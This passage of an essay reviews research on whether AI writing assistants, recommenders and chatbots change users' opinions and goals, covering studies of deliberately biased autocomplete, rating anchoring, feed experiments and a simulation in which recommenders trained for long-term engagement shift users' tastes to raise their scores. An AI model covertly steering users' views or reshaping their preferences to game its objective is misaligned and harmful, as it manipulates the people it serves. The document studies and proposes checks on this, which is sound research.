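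Verbeek also accepts that nobody can step outside all technology to judge it. Following Michel Foucault, he argues that people can still criticise it from within their own circumstances, by testing whether what seems necessary really is. They can ask where a technology's influence comes from, what it does and whether it could be different. The Google Glass discussions suggest that this is possible, since people criticised the device while they were still working out what privacy meant to them. Verbeek insists that some relations with technology are undesirable and that people can reject them, but his questions don't supply a standard for deciding which. A traveller might work out how an assistant led her to want a cooking class and still not know whether to regret it.

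### Four ways of using an assistant

One AI system can involve all four of Ihde's relations within a few minutes. Rost imagines someone sketching a garden on a tablet. She stops noticing the stylus as she draws the paths, which is an embodiment relation. A slider marked "Season" lets her read how the garden will look in autumn. When she draws a pond, the system suggests a water filter, as another person might. A simulation running in the background adds ripples to the water.

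Rost argues that the user's intentions develop in response to what the system does. In his thought experiment, someone sits down to draw and ends up planning a pond with a filter, which illustrates the claim but doesn't test it. He also argues that Heidegger's distinction between a tool in smooth use and an object of inspection breaks down here, because the language model is still building the tool while the person uses it. But the user in his example stops noticing the stylus and tablet, so parts of such a system can evidently still fade from attention.

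The relations therefore describe ways of using an assistant rather than types of product. Each suggests a different way the assistant could change its user's ends, and any of these suggestions could turn out to be false.

An inline suggestion is closest to embodiment. Suppose the woman going to Portugal is writing to a friend and types "I'm looking forward to", and the email program suggests "the food". If she accepts, the message now gives a reason for her trip in her own voice, and she may plan the rest of the week to fit it. To test this, researchers could give writers suggestions that lean in different directions and later ask them, away from the program, what they want. If the writers' messages differed but their wishes didn't, the program would have changed only the text.

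A summariser puts its user in a hermeneutic relation, because she reads the summary in place of the original. If she asks for a quiet seaside town, the summariser might reduce three hundred reviews of one town to two lines about its restaurants and beach. The summary amplifies what most reviewers mentioned and omits the one who couldn't sleep because of the bar downstairs. After reading several such summaries, she may begin to compare towns by their restaurants and forget that she asked for somewhere quiet.

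She may also just have a false belief about the town. Showing her the missing review would help distinguish these possibilities. If she immediately rejects the town for being noisy, she still wants quiet, and the summary misled her only about where to find it. The claim that summaries change people's goals would be hard to defend if readers of very different summaries chose by the same criteria as people who had read all the reviews.

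With a chat partner, the relation is one of alterity, meaning that the user deals with the assistant as another party. The woman may explain herself to the assistant, enjoy its approval or go along with an idea because the assistant seems keen on it. She could come away with new requirements and new reasons for them. This claim would fail if people who planned with a chatbot changed their goals no more than people who planned alone. It would also count against the claim if a printed list of the same suggestions changed people's plans just as much, because the suggestions would then explain the change and the feeling of dealing with another party would add nothing.

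A background agent can affect what someone wants by limiting the options she sees. If it always discards flights with a long stop in Madrid, she will never see one and decide to spend the day there. After months of this, she may lose interest in the choices she has handed over. If agents do shape wants this way, two groups of users whose agents filter by different rules should eventually want different things. If they still wanted the same things, or looked through the discarded options and wanted none of them, the agents would have saved them work without changing their ends.

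### Who stands behind the tool?

The woman's agent might have discarded those flights because another airline paid its developer. A study that described only her experience would miss this. Critics such as David Kaplan and Andrew Feenberg have long complained that philosophers who study one person with one tool neglect the firms, institutions and history behind the tool. Kaplan warned that the approach risked being "naïve to power". Longo and Kudina (2026) respond to this criticism in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*.

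The two main examples in this literature, Google Glass and ultrasound, show why the complaint matters. Kudina and Verbeek asked what privacy came to mean to people who discussed Google Glass. *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* (2020) examines the same device as a way to profit from data about its wearers and everyone they look at. Ultrasound has also become a political instrument. Some laws require a woman who wants an abortion to have a scan first and be shown the pictures. According to *Seeing, Feeling, Doing*, these laws presume that seeing the fetus changes how a woman may act towards it, and they force her to regard it as a being she is responsible for. The legislators' belief shows that people in power may choose a technology for the influence they expect it to have, though it doesn't prove that the pictures have that influence.

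Longo and Kudina reply that the critics treat mediation as static, with an isolated user meeting a finished tool. They study people who ask ChatGPT to describe them, and they trace four movements in what happens next.

1. The user enjoys the description and feels recognised. At this point she hardly notices the technology.
2. Something jars. One blogger found that his portrait "sounded like me without being about me". The user starts to examine the description and correct it.
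3. She shares it, and other people compare it with theirs. When one Reddit user posted a description as empathetic, thoughtful and occasionally self-critical, the joke was that this fitted basically everyone on Reddit.
4. Habits form. Users learn what to ask for and how to present themselves, while the system changes through retraining and feedback.

On this account, even a private chat is partly public, because the model draws on what many people have written and its users help set shared expectations about how people should describe themselves. Longo and Kudina add that people can judge a system without seeing its code, citing research on gig workers who learned to game Uber's surge pricing without access to the algorithm. They want designers to build in some friction so that users can revise and contest what a system tells them.

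This is a good answer to the charge that mediation theorists treat users as isolated individuals, but it is less convincing about the firms. Longo and Kudina's examples come largely from blogs, news articles, a Reddit thread and some small studies, so they mostly involve people who had thought about the descriptions enough to discuss them. Someone who accepted a flattering description and acted on it without discussing it would probably not appear in this evidence. People also know a lot about themselves, which helps them spot a bad description. Uber drivers can see the fares change, but a traveller who has never been to Portugal may have nothing to compare her itinerary with, and she can't see which hotels paid to be in it.

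Their attention to time does affect how researchers should test assistants. A single-session experiment may cover only the first, pleasant stage, before users have found anything to correct or formed any habits. A study that ended when the woman received her itinerary could show that she now wanted a cooking class, but researchers would have to ask her again after several more trips to learn whether she had begun to choose her holidays differently.

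## Does autocomplete change what writers think?

Researchers can test whether inline suggestions change what writers think by controlling the suggestions and comparing writers who saw different ones. When a writer pauses, the program sends her text to a language model, which proposes a continuation. She can accept, edit or ignore it. The next suggestion builds on the text she has by then.

In an experiment reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), participants accepted about 12% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. They typed past most of the others within half a second, perhaps without taking them in.

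The suggestions that writers do read can change how they work. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then went through a replay of the session with them. When a suggestion appeared, people tended to stop working out what they thought and start judging whether they agreed with it. One of them complained, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The assistant was drawing this writer's attention rather than fading from it. But it may have started to fade for two other participants, who said that after about four sentences they had come to trust it and had begun pressing tab without reading each suggestion to the end.

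### The first experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) provided the first evidence that such suggestions affect opinions as well as wording, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that criticised it.

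Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, each with hidden instructions to argue for one side. An instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the model went along with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence each time.

Independent judges then labelled the sentences people had written. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. Each assistant, whether favourable to social media or critical of it, roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would argue the same way.

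Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this explains part of the result. The effect on the text was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also appeared among those who took four to six minutes. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words from the assistant.

After the writing task, participants answered a survey question on whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter if millions of people use the same assistant. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their overall opinion beforehand, since stating it might have made them stick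 to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but we can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

Few participants seemed to notice the bias. Of those who probably agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. The question is clumsy, because a suggestion can be one-sided and still reasonable.

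Only 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of its influence. However, if the favourable assistant changed the answers of only about one person in ten, most of those who denied any influence on their opinion could have been right. A shift in opinion among the people who denied being influenced would be stronger evidence that they were unaware of it.

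### A larger test, with warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues, including Jakesch and Bhat, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in all, and preregistered both, meaning they fixed their plans in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

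In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

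On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who had written alone. That is roughly the same average shift as if half of them had moved one point.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure change in the same people. Those who wrote with the biased assistant, now running on GPT-4, moved towards its position, while the control group didn't move. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports the same pattern across all of them. Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately chosen a topic on which few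 people have entrenched views, but here the effect also appeared on issues as contested as the death penalty.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in their views. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that Williams-Ceci had expected at least some benefit, because warnings and debriefings protected people against misinformation in earlier research. Her team now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion.

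A warning about bias also differs from a correction. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who knows that the program is biased against the death penalty may still find that a good argument. The failure of these warnings is therefore little evidence about whether awareness protects people in general.

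About 30% of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, yet their attitudes shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none would have been less keen on testing to begin with, and the comparison would underestimate the effect on them.

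The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the model taught people some arguments they hadn't heard. But people saw the list before they began writing, while the suggestions arrived as they were deciding what to say and continued their own sentences. If Bhat's interviewees are typical, inline suggestions also take up more attention than a list that people can skim and forget, so the result doesn't show that fading makes a tool more influential.

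### Why might writing change a belief?

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism, and she named three possible ones. Suppose a man with no strong views on school tests accepts a suggestion that tests help teachers find struggling pupils, and an hour later he says he favours testing.

- **Cognitive dissonance:** he is uncomfortable about having argued for something he doesn't quite believe, so he changes his belief to match.
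- **Self-perception:** he looks at what he wrote and infers that he must be in favour. This theory comes from the psychologist Daryl Bem, and as *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) explains, it doesn't require any inner conflict.
- **Biased scanning:** when he is deciding how to answer, the struggling pupils come to mind more easily than the arguments against testing.

Psychologists have long studied the first explanation by asking people to write essays against their own views. *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* describes one such experiment, repeated in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. Dissonance theory also predicts a larger change when people feel they chose to write the essay, since they can't blame the experimenter. But students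 who could choose whether to argue for higher tuition fees changed no more than students who were told to, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. So there is good evidence that writing can change an attitude, but less evidence that discomfort is the reason.

Discomfort is even less likely to explain autocomplete's effect. Bhat's interviewees mostly accepted suggestions that they agreed with or that didn't contradict them. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong", and ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, which are all real problems. Judging each suggestion on its own couldn't show the writer that the assistant was offering only one side. Similarly, the woman planning her trip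 to Portugal judged the cooking class without asking what else she could do on a Tuesday.

Self-perception explains the comparison with the list fairly well. People who read the list still composed every sentence themselves, so there was less bias in their own text from which to infer an opinion. It is a weaker explanation for the people who accepted no suggestions, because someone who has just rejected five arguments for testing might well infer that he opposes it.

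The suggestions could still have influenced what those people wrote in their own words. Bhat and colleagues checked the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. If a writer saw at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. In the parts that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Part of this association must come from the model continuing topics the writer had already raised. But the experiment assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with no assistant. A writer who accepted no suggestions could therefore have produced a slanted essay and drawn conclusions about their own views from it. Some of the interviewees instead wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disliked, which on this theory should have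 pushed them away from the assistant's view.

The debriefings are also a problem for the self-perception explanation. People who learned straight after writing that a biased program had steered their essays had a reason to treat the essays as poor evidence of what they thought, yet their views shifted just as much. They may have dismissed the information because they felt in control. Nearly all of Bhat's interviewees felt that way, and one said, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back."

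Biased scanning fits more of the results. A rejected suggestion can still bring an argument to mind, and people don't forget the argument when they learn where it came from. But biased scanning explains the weaker effect of the list only if arguments stick better when people see them while searching for something to say. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it separately.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether participants went along with the assistant out of something like politeness. They found little sign of this in participants' comments, although most participants credited the assistant with expertise.

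Researchers could test these explanations against each other by asking people to list points on both sides before the survey. This should shrink the effect if it occurs because certain arguments are easier to recall, but shrink it less if people are inferring their opinion from an essay they still remember writing. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. Biased scanning is a good reason to do this, but the experiments didn't test that habit either.

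None of these explanations requires the tool to fade from the writer's attention. Biased scanning resembles what Slovic found with the gamblers in Las Vegas, whose preferences depended on what the question made them notice.

### Assistants without a planted bias

In the experiments described so far, researchers told the model which side to take. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended view, which is far more one-sided than the suggestions in most people's email programs. Agarwal and colleagues instead used GPT-4o with no instruction to favour any culture. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half had autocomplete.

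The model still favoured certain answers, always suggesting pizza or sushi first for a favourite food and Christmas first for a festival. Its suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike. Indian essays also shifted more towards unassisted American writing than American essays did towards unassisted Indian writing, though both effects were small.

A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 91% of unassisted essays, but only 84% of those written with suggestions. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. It could have reached 55% by always answering "Indian", because more of the assisted writers were Indian. The emails didn't mention food or festivals, so the change must have involved style as well as subject matter. In the essays about Diwali, people writing alone mentioned details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions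 wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

These results are about text, and since roughly half of the average assisted Indian essay came from the model, it is unsurprising that the essays became more alike. To find out whether people's preferences had changed as well, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what they chose to write about. No Indian writing without suggestions picked sushi as a favourite food, but it appeared in three assisted essays. Christmas was the favourite festival for 3 of 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them, which is almost the same share. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions, and nobody asked the participants who wrote about sushi whether they would order it.

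People who ask a chatbot for a whole draft give it more control over the text, and the direction of the change seems to depend on the task. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a language model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use it, so those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

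*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found a change in the other direction. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph. Readers who didn't know which was which judged the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, even after the writers had edited them. The two studies' results may differ partly because these writers had already told the model their position, which it could then strengthen.

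The writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs 63% of the time. Just over half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Yet most writers said they didn't want AI to make them sound more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it.

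If people infer their opinions from text they have approved, these writers might have become slightly more extreme, but Röttger and colleagues didn't measure their attitudes afterwards. The evidence that autocomplete changes attitudes still comes from studies of deliberately biased assistants, while studies of ordinary assistants mainly show changes in the text.

### From attitudes to goals

It is also unclear how long the changes last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the writing task and again shortly after it, but not later. The effect might disappear by the next morning, or it might build up in someone who accepts suggestions every day. People may also be more careful when writing to their boss than when writing about fracking for a paid study.

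Even a lasting change of attitude might not change what someone sets out to do. Participants rated an issue on a scale, but they did not have to choose between options, make a plan or give something up. A woman whose email program kept suggesting that she was looking forward to the food in Portugal might rate Portuguese cooking half a point higher and still book the flat on the beach.

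## Do recommender systems change what people want?

Recommender systems select videos, posts and products for people and record enormous numbers of their choices. These records seem more useful than opinion surveys for finding out whether software changes what its users want, but they are hard to interpret.

A recommender typically predicts how likely a user is to click on, watch or like each item in a pool, then puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. It learns to predict this from the user's past behaviour and that of similar people. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) explains that these systems mostly infer people's tastes and put direct questions mainly to new members.

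Suppose the woman going to Portugal watches travel videos in the evenings, and over a month the share of her clicks that go to cooking videos rises from 50% to 80%. She may have developed a taste for cooking, or the recommender may just have shown her more cooking videos.

The Boltzmann formula for choice, with a term added for what she sees, shows why her clicks can't settle this. The chance that she picks an item depends both on how often it appears in her list and on how well it matches her tastes:

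$$P(x) \propto P_{\text{shown}}(x)\, e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u}$$

Here $x$ describes the item, $u$ describes her tastes, $x^{\top} u$ is how well the two match, and $\beta$ is again how reliably she chooses. If she still likes all the videos equally but four in five are about cooking, 80% of her clicks will go to cooking. The same share will go to cooking if only half the videos are about it but her tastes have changed so that she is four times as likely to pick one of those.

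A company that kept a record of every list could tell these two cases apart if the formula described her choices correctly. It would still have to consider a third possibility, that she had always liked cooking videos but had never come across one. Ratings don't solve the problem either. As *You Know What You Will Like* points out, viewers mostly rate things they picked because they thought they would enjoy them. Viewers are also inconsistent from one occasion to the next, like the people who label data for AI training, and a rating may depend on what the system has just told them.

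### Ratings follow the prediction

Many sites show a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this four stars". In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues tested the effect of these predictions on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. Members re-rated films they had rated before. When they saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the site showed a prediction one star above or below the earlier rating, they tended to move towards it. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* adds that some ratings changed from negative to positive, or the reverse.

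In a second experiment, members rated films they hadn't rated before, and their ratings again leaned towards the system's prediction, whether or not the researchers had altered it. Members were less satisfied with the system when its predictions were inaccurate, so they evidently sensed that something was wrong but followed the predictions anyway.

These members had seen the films some time earlier, so the prediction may have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ruled this out by having people rate a television programme right after watching it. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Some saw a made-up prediction of 4.5 stars out of 5, some saw 1.5 stars, and a control group saw none.

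The control group gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. Those who saw the high prediction before watching gave it 3.48, and those who saw the low one gave it 2.78. When the prediction appeared only after the episode, the averages were 3.43 and 2.88, and the timing made no statistically significant difference. The prediction therefore shifted ratings by a similar amount even when it came too late to affect how people watched the episode. This suggests that it mainly influenced how people chose a rating, rather than how much they enjoyed the comedy.

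Some participants read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap in ratings between people shown high and low predictions was 0.25 stars instead of 0.70, too small to distinguish from chance in groups of about thirty. The warnings about biased autocomplete had no such effect. One likely reason is that people can judge a predicted rating only by how much they trust the system, whereas an argument about the death penalty can persuade someone who distrusts its source.

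In the second experiment, 197 people watched programmes chosen by a working recommender, and the researchers raised or lowered some of the predicted ratings shown to them by 1.5 stars. People rated programmes 0.40 stars above the system's true prediction when the researchers had raised it, and 0.12 stars below when they had lowered it. Average ratings were almost identical whether people saw the true prediction or no prediction, so an accurate recommender may have little effect on ratings overall.

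A third experiment used jokes, so that each of 61 people could rate many items with differently altered predictions. Their ratings shifted in proportion to the alteration. In *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, a set of slides on this research, Adomavicius reports an average shift of 0.35 stars for each star added to the prediction.

How a site displays its prediction somewhat affects how much that prediction shifts users' ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, compared seven displays, including stars, bars, exact numbers and a binary verdict. When they moved predictions one star up or down, users' ratings shifted with every display, and the resulting gap ranged from 0.45 stars with the binary verdict to 0.80 with exact numbers.

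In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, randomly assigned recommendations for digital songs also changed how much people said they would pay, even after researchers accounted for their preferences. Such an amount is closer to a choice than a star rating is. But to find out whether tastes had changed, researchers would have to follow people for longer and see, for example, whether those who had rated the comedy more highly were more likely to watch a second episode.

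Even if tastes stay the same, the pull on ratings distorts what a system learns from them. If a viewer would have given a show three stars and the system predicts four, a pull of 0.35 raises her rating to 3.35. The prediction then appears to be off by 0.65 stars instead of a full star, and the system overestimates how much she likes such shows.

The prediction was clearly visible in all of these experiments, so none of the effects depended on the system fading from attention. The order of a feed is much easier to overlook.

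### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have tested the effects of ranking by randomly assigning people different feeds and then asking about their politics. Four sets of experiments are especially informative.

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one. This changed how much political content those users saw, and they used the platforms less.

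Liu and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) tested whether YouTube traps people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content. They built a video site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments in which they gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations.

In a study published in *Science* the same year, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved these posts up or down.

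The fourth study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), also concerns X. It used X's own settings, which in 2023 let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one, the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

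| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted instead of balanced video recommendations | Short-term exposure | Limited effects on policy opinions |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved up or down on X | 10 days | Feelings about the other party shifted by about 2 points out of 100 |
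| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological on X | 7 weeks | No detectable effect on political attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked on X | 7 weeks | Attitudes to policies and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small for any one person. In percentages, 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

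Whether a study found effects seems to depend more on what the researchers changed than on how long the experiment ran. Piccardi and colleagues found effects in ten days, while three-month experiments on Facebook and Instagram produced no detectable effects. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from many of the same people.

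Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also explains the null result at Meta. Nearly everyone there had been using a ranked feed for years, so the experiment could only take it away. They cite as support a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed, and political polarisation fell.

The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups of users. X used the ranked feed by default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it, and such people may react differently to new content. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

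The effect also depends on which attitude is measured. The experiment that shifted views on Trump and Ukraine didn't change party allegiance or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Many people settled these feelings long ago, whereas a war or a prosecution keeps producing news on which they have yet to form a view. Similarly, Hoeffler and Ariely expected people to construct preferences mostly in unfamiliar areas. Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings about the other party, but they had singled out the posts most likely to affect those feelings. X's algorithm changed many kinds of content at once and showed people much more entertainment.

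All of these are attitudes. The closest measure of a preference in the four studies is whom people on X chose to follow. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the group that switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of the group that didn't. The researchers also calculated what each person's chronological feed would contain after the experiment, and for people who had switched, it held 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

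Even here, it is hard to separate taste from exposure. Someone who follows a conservative activist may have come to like such posts, or may have always liked them and only just found the account. Once she follows it, she sees more of its posts, and this continued exposure may sustain her opinions. A cleaner test would have two groups use different recommenders for several weeks and then choose from the same list, including accounts that neither group had seen before. If their choices differed, the reason couldn't be a difference in what they were shown at the moment of choice.

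### Predicting a shift before it happens

Experiments like these reveal an effect only after people have experienced it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate it beforehand. The paper focuses mainly on systems trained to maximise long-term engagement, because such training can reward a system for making its users easier to satisfy.

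Their method has four steps:

1. **Collect records** of the lists that past recommenders showed and the items people picked.
2. **Train a model of changing tastes.** From a user's history, a neural network estimates what she will like next. Nobody can observe her tastes directly, so training adjusts the estimates until they predict her actual choices through a formula like the one given earlier.
3. **Simulate the new recommender.** It produces a list, the model picks an item as the user might, and that choice becomes part of her history for the next round. After many rounds, the designers can see where her tastes are heading.
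4. **Compare the result with a "safe shift"**, a change in tastes that the designers are willing to trust.

Carroll and colleagues try two definitions of a safe shift in preferences. The first is no change from the user's initial tastes. They call this very crude, because people's tastes also change for good reasons. The second is the way her tastes would change if the recommender picked items at random. They call these changes "natural" shifts and use them to approximate an inaction baseline, which is how her preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. Whether her later tastes should be judged against such a baseline is a separate, ethical question.

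To measure the distance from a safe shift, they take the items she picks under the new recommender and score them twice:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she picks at step $t$, $u_t$ represents her tastes under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the tastes she would have had under the safe shift. The distance is large when she enjoys items she wouldn't otherwise have enjoyed. Designers can use it to flag a recommender for closer inspection or as a penalty during training. A recommender trained with the penalty has to find items that score well by her current, initial and natural tastes, weighted equally.

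Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and trained the model on three-quarters of them. The simulated users adapt to what they expect to see, and their tastes gradually shift to better suit the lists they receive. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, so a recommender can raise engagement by shifting users toward those tastes.

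The following scores come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Higher scores mean the items suited the users better by the given standard.

| Training aim | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

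The system that aimed at long-term engagement did best when judged by the tastes its users acquired while using it, but its recommendations were worth almost nothing when judged by users' original tastes. A company that measured only engagement would have judged it the best of the three. The system that aimed at immediate engagement also changed its users' tastes, though less, so optimizing only for immediate engagement doesn't prevent the problem.

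The penalised system predictably did better on the two measures it had trained on, so its loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising might not consider slight. Their most encouraging result is that the penalised system did nearly as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43, when they trained it using only simulations from the learned model, without access to the users' true tastes.

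These results come from a simulation and don't show that real recommenders shift tastes in this way. The researchers deliberately built an environment in which a long-term system would gain by manipulating people, and they note that not every real setting will be like that. Real people's tastes also change as they learn about the world, which the simulated users couldn't do. The method also depends on knowing how tastes turn into choices. When the researchers gave the model a somewhat wrong formula for this, its estimates held up well, but they could check this only because they had written the users' tastes themselves.

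A company could test the model on real users by forecasting what people would choose after some weeks on a new recommender, randomly assigning the recommender to some of them, and comparing their choices with the forecast. Accurate forecasts wouldn't prove that the model's hidden "tastes" were real, but they would give designers more reason to take its warnings seriously.

### From feeds to assistants

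An assistant also narrows the options out of the user's sight. When the woman asks for quiet towns on the Portuguese coast, it may name five out of a hundred, and she can't choose one that neither of them mentions. If she ends up at a cooking school, researchers have to ask, as they did with her videos, whether the assistant changed what she wanted or only what she knew about.

Switching X's algorithm on and switching it off had different effects, which suggests that studying only what happens when people stop using an assistant could be misleading. If people who have used one for years stop for a month and still want the same things, the assistant may have had no effect, or its effects may have outlasted its use, for example because someone now subscribes to a cooking school's newsletter. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to give an assistant to people who have never had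 one, and there are fewer such people every year.

The rating experiments apply less directly to assistants. An assistant that writes "you'll love this class" resembles a site that predicts four and a half stars, and it could similarly raise the rating the user gives its answer. But that sentence also flatters and persuades, and the experiments tested only the effect of displaying a predicted rating.

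Carroll and colleagues' method would be even harder to apply to an assistant. A recommender picks from a catalogue, so its designers can record what it showed and simulate one that picks at random. An assistant composes its replies, and it can describe the same class in countless ways, giving different reasons to go each time. An assistant that chose words at random would produce nonsense, so simulating one wouldn't show how the user's wishes would have developed without the assistant. A better comparison might be a search engine, a guidebook or a human travel agent, though each would also influence the user.

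An assistant can also answer a user's doubts about a cooking class and then book it, whereas most recommenders leave the booking to her. Paying a deposit gives her a new reason to want the class, and a week of lessons may give her a taste for cooking that a list of videos would not have. The effects measured on feeds are therefore a poor guide to the size of an assistant's influence. That influence could also be smaller than a feed's, because she can question an assistant or ask it for other options.

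In one respect, assistants are easier to study than feeds. People seldom tell a feed what they are looking for, so researchers rely heavily on interpreting their clicks. The woman told her assistant at the start that she wanted a cheap, quiet week by the sea, so researchers can compare her bookings with that request to see whether her goal has changed.

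## Do conversational assistants change users' goals and values?

A conversation with an assistant leaves a written record of what the user asked for and when. Researchers can go back through it and look for the point at which each part of her goal appeared. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* does this with a method called CoTrace, which describes a goal $g$ as an outcome and a set of requirements:

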